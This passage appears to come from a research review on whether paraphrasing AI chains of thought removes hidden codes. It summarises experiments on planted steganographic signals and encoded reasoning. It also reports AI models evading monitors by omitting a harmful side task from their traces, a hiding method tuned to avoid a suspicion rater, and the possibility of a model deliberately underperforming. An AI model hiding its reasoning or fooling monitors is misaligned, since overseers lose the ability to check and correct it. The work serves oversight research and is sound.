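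In Cloud and colleagues' tests, the trait also passed reliably only between models with the same or a very similar starting point. A paraphraser from a different model family should therefore be less likely to introduce its own trait, although *Phantom Transfer* found that some traits can cross between families. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model.

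### The differences compared

The middle column compares a deliberate code with an author's style under the same amount of rewriting.

| Difference | Effect on a code's survival | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A code may depend on a few exact words | Less likely to survive | Good for short texts: paraphrasing often defeats token-level watermarks |
| A code may repeat its message | More likely to survive | Good for very short messages: longer texts restored detection (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) |
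| A code may be in content that the paraphraser has to keep | More likely to survive | Indirect: topic and ideas survive best in authorship tests |
| Hidden reasoning may need many more bits than naming an author | Less likely for long calculations, no clear effect for one-bit conclusions | The arithmetic is solid, but how many bits a model would need to hide is unknown |
| A model may share conventions with itself | More likely to survive | Weak: traits did not pass through reading alone (Cloud and colleagues) |
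| The paraphraser may be weaker than the model | More likely to survive | Plausible examples and a simple calculation (Roger and Greenblatt) |
| Developers may train the paraphraser last | Less likely to survive | Mostly argument, with indirect support from adapted attributors |
| Developers may train the model with paraphrasing in place | More likely to survive | Mostly argument, with the same indirect support |

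## Testing paraphrasers on AI reasoning

Researchers have tested paraphrasers on AI-written text in two ways. Some plant a known signal, have a model paraphrase the text, and measure how much of the signal a decoder can recover. Others paraphrase a model's ordinary reasoning traces and check whether the new wording makes them less useful. Planted signals may be unlike any that a model would develop in training, and nobody knows whether the ordinary traces contained a signal to remove.

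*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used ordinary traces and found that their exact phrasing made little difference to how well the models of the time solved maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that those models were probably not hiding useful steps in their wording, since paraphrasing would then have lowered their accuracy. Roger and Greenblatt therefore had no natural examples to study, so they planted hidden messages themselves.

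### Planted messages in a model's answers

Roger and Greenblatt tried six ways of hiding a message in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions. They adapted two from watermarks and based the other four on instructions to a language model. GPT-4 wrote many of the answers, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them.

Their estimate of how much of a message got through, the capacity in bits, is equivalent to

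$$C=n-H(f)-(1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the message in bits, $f$ is how often the decoder recovers the whole message, and $H(f)$ is the uncertainty about whether its guess is right. This is Fano's inequality with $2^n$ messages instead of $K$ authors and an error rate of $1-f$.

For example, suppose a decoder recovers a 6-bit message half the time. There are 64 possible messages, so

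$$C=6-H(0.5)-0.5\log_2 63=6-1-2.99=2.01$$

About two of the six bits survive. Half would be three, but about one more is lost because there is no way to tell which of the decoder's guesses are right.

Like any result from Fano's inequality, this is a minimum. Suppose a 30-bit message consists of six characters, and a decoder always gets the first five right and the last one wrong. The formula gives a capacity of almost zero, although 25 bits got through. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their formula underestimates capacity, but they got similar results with two other approximations, so partial recovery was probably not a big problem in their data.

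Several methods could hide many bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality, but after paraphrasing, nearly all of them had a capacity below 2 bits per answer. The answers averaged roughly 750 to 1,300 characters, so Roger and Greenblatt put the limit at about 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the methods that lowered answer quality the most got more than 1 bit through, and training would normally discourage a model from writing worse answers.

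A low average can include some complete successes. For a 30-bit message, a capacity of 2 bits means the decoder recovers the entire message about 8% of the time. That success rate would be of little use for a long hidden calculation, which needs every step, but it could matter if a single message were enough to cause harm.

Roger and Greenblatt also had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked, so they could penalise answers with an obvious hidden message. This worked against the most blatant methods. But one method, modified to use the rating to avoid suspicion, still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser with only a small loss of quality.

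GPT-4 judged the answers by comparing them with reference answers. Paraphrasing made very little difference to the scores on maths questions but lowered the score on general instructions by 8%. On the maths questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. They also did better than new solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphraser was using GPT-4's reasoning and not just solving the problem again.

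Roger and Greenblatt got these results with fixed decoders built from programs and prompts, and did not train any of them on paraphrased answers. In stylometry, such training has sometimes restored nearly all of an attributor's accuracy, so 3 bits per kilobyte is a result for these methods, not a general limit on how much signal can survive.

### Training on original and paraphrased traces

Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, developed the test, which compares a copy of a base model trained on original traces with another copy trained on paraphrases. The traces all led to correct answers and come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the base model. If the paraphraser removed useful hidden steps, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. The test doesn't require knowing what code the model might be using.

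Roger took 10,000 reasoning traces that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for maths problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of a base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH, a standard set of maths problems. Results were also similar for four weaker base models, although all four solved fewer problems.

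The traces contributed to the answers. A copy of one of the weaker base models trained to answer with an empty trace did poorly. So did a copy trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it extra room to compute but no written reasoning.

In the comments on the post, Roger gives a rough limit on how much hidden reasoning the test could have missed:

$$\text{benefit of hidden reasoning}\;\le\;\frac{\text{accuracy gap between the copies}}{\text{share of the code that paraphrasing removes}}$$

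The gap was about 1.4 percentage points. Judging by the paraphrases, Roger thought it very likely that they had removed at least 20% of any code in the wording. If so, hidden reasoning would account for at most about 7 points of accuracy, whereas using a trace raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

The limit depends heavily on the 20% figure. When Sun and colleagues trained networks to recognise chatbots from paraphrased answers, 92% of the above-chance accuracy survived. If paraphrasing removed only 8% of a hidden code, the limit would be about 18 points. For hidden reasoning to account for the full 50 points, more than 97% of the code would have to survive. This seems unlikely for a code in the exact wording. However, a code in the meaning might survive completely, and then the test would give no limit.

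Roger calls this argument a rough sketch, partly because a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit of a trace. The rest of the trace could then contain hidden reasoning that adds little to accuracy on maths problems but that an overseer would still want to see.

One commenter objected that the paraphraser might consistently replace one pattern with another. The copy trained on paraphrases could then learn the new pattern, just as an adapted attributor can learn the reversed preferences when a program reverses every writer's preference for contractions. Roger shared this concern, but expected the paraphraser to make different patterns alike or vary them at random, which would break the link between the original patterns and the paraphrased ones.

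Another of Roger's experiments provides some weak evidence on this question. Roger had Claude paraphrase pieces of each trace separately, which made the style less consistent. The copy trained on these paraphrases did slightly worse. The separate paraphrases may have removed more of a hidden pattern, or inconsistent traces may just be harder to learn from.

Another commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might recognise a code used by a closely related model and preserve it. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see results with other paraphrasers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was hard to use because it often wouldn't paraphrase the test's long traces. Roger also thought it would be interesting to repeat the test with shorter traces. A model that has to keep its reasoning short has more to gain from packing extra information into each word.

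The most direct test of paraphrasing as a safeguard would be to paraphrase a trace while the model is still reasoning and make the model continue from the paraphrase. Roger's exploratory attempts at this lowered accuracy, but the drop may have had nothing to do with hidden information. Telling the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its MATH accuracy by 7%. Roger suggests first training a model on traces divided into blocks, so that it learns the format before the paraphrasing starts.

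### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic used Roger's test in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that training on paraphrased traces did not lower performance. As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had published a test for encoded reasoning.

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using 9,000 maths traces and the same paraphraser as before, Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy tried every problem in an internal benchmark 16 times, and the copies' scores were very similar. To save resources, Anthropic took the traces from an earlier version of the model, which had already been through most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to develop gradually if it develops at all.

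Anthropic concludes that most of the information Mythos Preview uses in its maths traces is probably understandable to humans. The experiment shows only that anything Sonnet 4's paraphrasing removed was not important for solving these problems. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on the assumption that Sonnet 4 would have removed a code that humans couldn't read. The maths traces didn't involve tools, so the result may not apply to a model working as an agent.

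A model can also hide its reasoning by leaving it out of the trace. The same system card describes tests in which models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Under realistic conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0–3%. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's advantage at longer reasoning lengths to its leaving the side task out of its trace. Comparing original and paraphrased traces would not detect this, because the omitted reasoning is in neither.

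Later models still have this ability. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. A result from an older Claude model is therefore weaker evidence about the current ones, though this ability doesn't mean Mythos 5.1 uses a code.

### Signals in format, wording and meaning

Roger's test assumes that paraphrasing removes codes. Anwar and colleagues checked this assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarise invented loan applications and, separately, to decide from a summary whether to accept the application. The correct decision depended only on the applicant's nationality. The summaries contained a planted signal of the nationality but did not state it openly.

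An applicant's finances also pointed to the correct decision, but only about 70% of the time. The trained decoder was right 100% of the time on the original summaries, so it must have been using the signal.

Anwar and colleagues tested six signals, two each in the format, wording and meaning of the summary. They tested each signal separately with two paraphrasers, both based on the model that wrote the summaries. The mild paraphraser used a version of Roger's instructions, adapted for text that isn't about maths. The strong one had instructions to disrupt every possible hidden channel in the format and wording while preserving the content. The table gives the decoder's accuracy on 1,000 paraphrased summaries per signal, averaged over three training runs; guessing would give 50%.

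| Signal | Accuracy, mild | Retention, mild | Accuracy, strong | Retention, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, first signal | 100% | 100% | 61% | 22% |
| Format, second signal | 96% | 92% | 74% | 48% |
| Wording, first signal | 84% | 68% | 38% | −24% |
| Wording, second signal | 50% | 0% | 52% | 4% |
| Meaning, first signal | 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Meaning, second signal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

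The mild paraphraser left five of the six signals wholly or partly readable, even though the four in format and wording were simple and had no built-in redundancy. The strong paraphraser weakened those four but had little effect on the two in the meaning, as the argument about faithful rewriting predicts.

The amount of rewriting explains much of the difference between the paraphrasers. In the mild paraphrases, 27% to 54% of the two-word sequences were new, compared with 68% to 84% in the strong ones. Even the strong paraphraser, which replaced most of the wording, did not remove the signals in the meaning.

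The strong paraphraser also damaged the content. For each signal, Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 100 paraphrases with their originals, checking financial facts, employment details and any additions or omissions. The model judged that the strong paraphraser had damaged 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the signal, and that the mild one had damaged at most 6%.

Some of these errors would matter to a lender. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". The paraphraser also replaced exact figures with vague descriptions or left them out. These mistakes are plausible enough that a reader without the original might not notice them.

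To see how much the damage affected decisions, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that had no planted signal. A model trained to judge ordinary summaries was right 69% of the time before strong paraphrasing and 66% afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications it should have accepted, but fell from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected. The vaguer summaries often omitted the high expenses or poor cash flow that would have justified a rejection. An experimenter who checked only overall accuracy might have concluded that the paraphraser did little harm.

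Anwar and colleagues argue that these problems make the comparison of original and paraphrased traces hard to interpret whatever the result. If the two copies do equally well, both may have learned a code that survived paraphrasing, which was also their objection to Anthropic's test. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged ordinary reasoning. They add that the base model might fail to learn a code even from the original traces. Both copies would then do equally well even though the source model had been using a code.

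A null result still has some value despite this criticism. The strong paraphraser provides reasonable evidence that instructions can make a paraphraser more likely to remove a simple code in the wording. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it planted several known codes in similar maths traces, showed that its paraphraser removed them, and then found no difference between the two copies trained on ordinary traces. Even then, it couldn't rule out codes in the meaning.

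### Decoders trained only on original summaries

Anwar and colleagues trained their decoders only on unparaphrased summaries. The retentions in the table are therefore for fixed decoders, and some are probably too low, as retentions were for fixed attributors in stylometry.

The clearest sign of this is the 38% accuracy on the first wording signal after strong paraphrasing. A decoder that always gave the opposite answer would be right 62% of the time, which gives a retention of 24% instead of −24%. A decoder trained on paraphrased summaries might do better still. For the second wording signal, accuracy was close to 50% with both paraphrasers, but this doesn't prove that the signal was gone either, because the decoder might have been giving the same answer to nearly every unfamiliar summary.

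Here too, a fixed decoder is a fair stand-in for the model only if developers introduce the paraphraser after training. In the comparison of two copies of the base model, one copy also adapts, because it learns from paraphrases. Anwar and colleagues did not train new decoders or base models on their paraphrased summaries, so the experiment does not show how much of each signal they could have learned to use.

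A better test would keep the same summaries and signals but train a second decoder on half of the paraphrases and test it on the other half. If that decoder also did no better than guessing from the applicant's finances, that would be much stronger evidence that paraphrasing had removed the signal. The experimenter could repeat the test with several paraphrases of each summary, since a decoder may be able to read a weak signal by combining them.

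### How far the planted signals resemble real ones

Anwar and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their results. They taught the model each signal with explicit examples, and a code that developed during reinforcement learning might be less consistent and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also probably offer more ways to put a signal in the meaning than maths solutions do. A real code might combine several kinds of signal and be harder to remove than any of the six they taught. Their experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail on real traces.

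The planted signals were also messages about a known fact, and Schulz and colleagues found in September 2026 that hidden reasoning is generally much harder for models to learn than hidden messaging.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model to vary the tone of its summaries with the applicant's nationality, and penalised it for mentioning the nationality explicitly. Its accuracy on the loan decisions reached about 90%, well above the 70% achievable from the applicants' finances alone. But the signal wasn't hidden from another capable reader. When the trained model and an untrained copy were compared on the summaries, both were right 88% of the time.

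This result is encouraging for an overseer who can read the trace, but it comes from one model at one stage of training. Anwar and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar task in which longer training produced a private code that an untrained model could not read.

### A paraphraser trained to expose hidden content

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring hidden content by comparing how much two readers gain from a trace. The informed reader knows the code, and the outsider does not. In terms of usable information, the normalised gap is

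$$1-\frac{\text{outsider's gain from the trace}}{\text{informed reader's gain from the trace}}$$

The gap is 75% if the trace raises the informed reader's accuracy by 40 points and the outsider's by 10, and zero if both gain 40 points. Unlike Roger's test, this comparison doesn't require a paraphraser to remove the code. In the loan experiment, the informed decoder was 27 to 52 percentage points more accurate than the outsider on all six kinds of summary, including those with a signal in the meaning.

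An unfamiliar style can also create a gap. On one set of summaries, the outsider was right only 47.8% of the time, partly because the summaries were unlike those in its training. When Anwar and colleagues told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2%. The rewriting added no information, but it made the existing information easier to use and closed about a third of the original gap.

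Anwar and colleagues then used the gap to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, as a paraphraser. The traces it rewrote came from a model that had learned to use code words while tracking the result of a series of coin flips. These traces raised that model's accuracy by 52 percentage points, but an outsider's by only about 4. They rewarded the paraphraser for reducing the gap and penalised it when a rewritten trace changed the informed reader's answer.

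The trained paraphraser nearly closed the gap between the outsider and the informed reader by making the hidden content readable to the outsider, while the informed reader kept its benefit from the trace. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for reducing the gap, helped the outsider much less. This suggests that ordinary instructions to preserve the answer are not enough to make a paraphraser expose a code.

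A paraphraser that puts hidden reasoning into plain language would fail a test that measured only how much information survived, because an informed reader could still use all of it. For oversight, however, exposing hidden reasoning may be more useful than deleting it, because a monitor can then examine the reasoning and the model can still use any steps it needs for its task. Since the paraphraser doesn't have to remove the signal, it avoids part of the conflict between removing a signal and preserving the content.

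The experiment was small, and its conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew the correct outcome of each series of coin flips and had a model that could use the code, so they could reward the paraphraser for making the same information available to an outsider. With a production model, developers might not know whether any reader understood a code, and a model that did understand it might deliberately perform badly to make its advantage over an outsider look smaller.

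The result also depends on the task the developers choose. A paraphraser trained to make the answers to maths problems readable won't necessarily expose a remark about avoiding detection. A hidden instruction for later might not affect the model's performance on the current task. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a collection of tasks based on specific risks, but this would still miss hidden information that matters only in untested situations.
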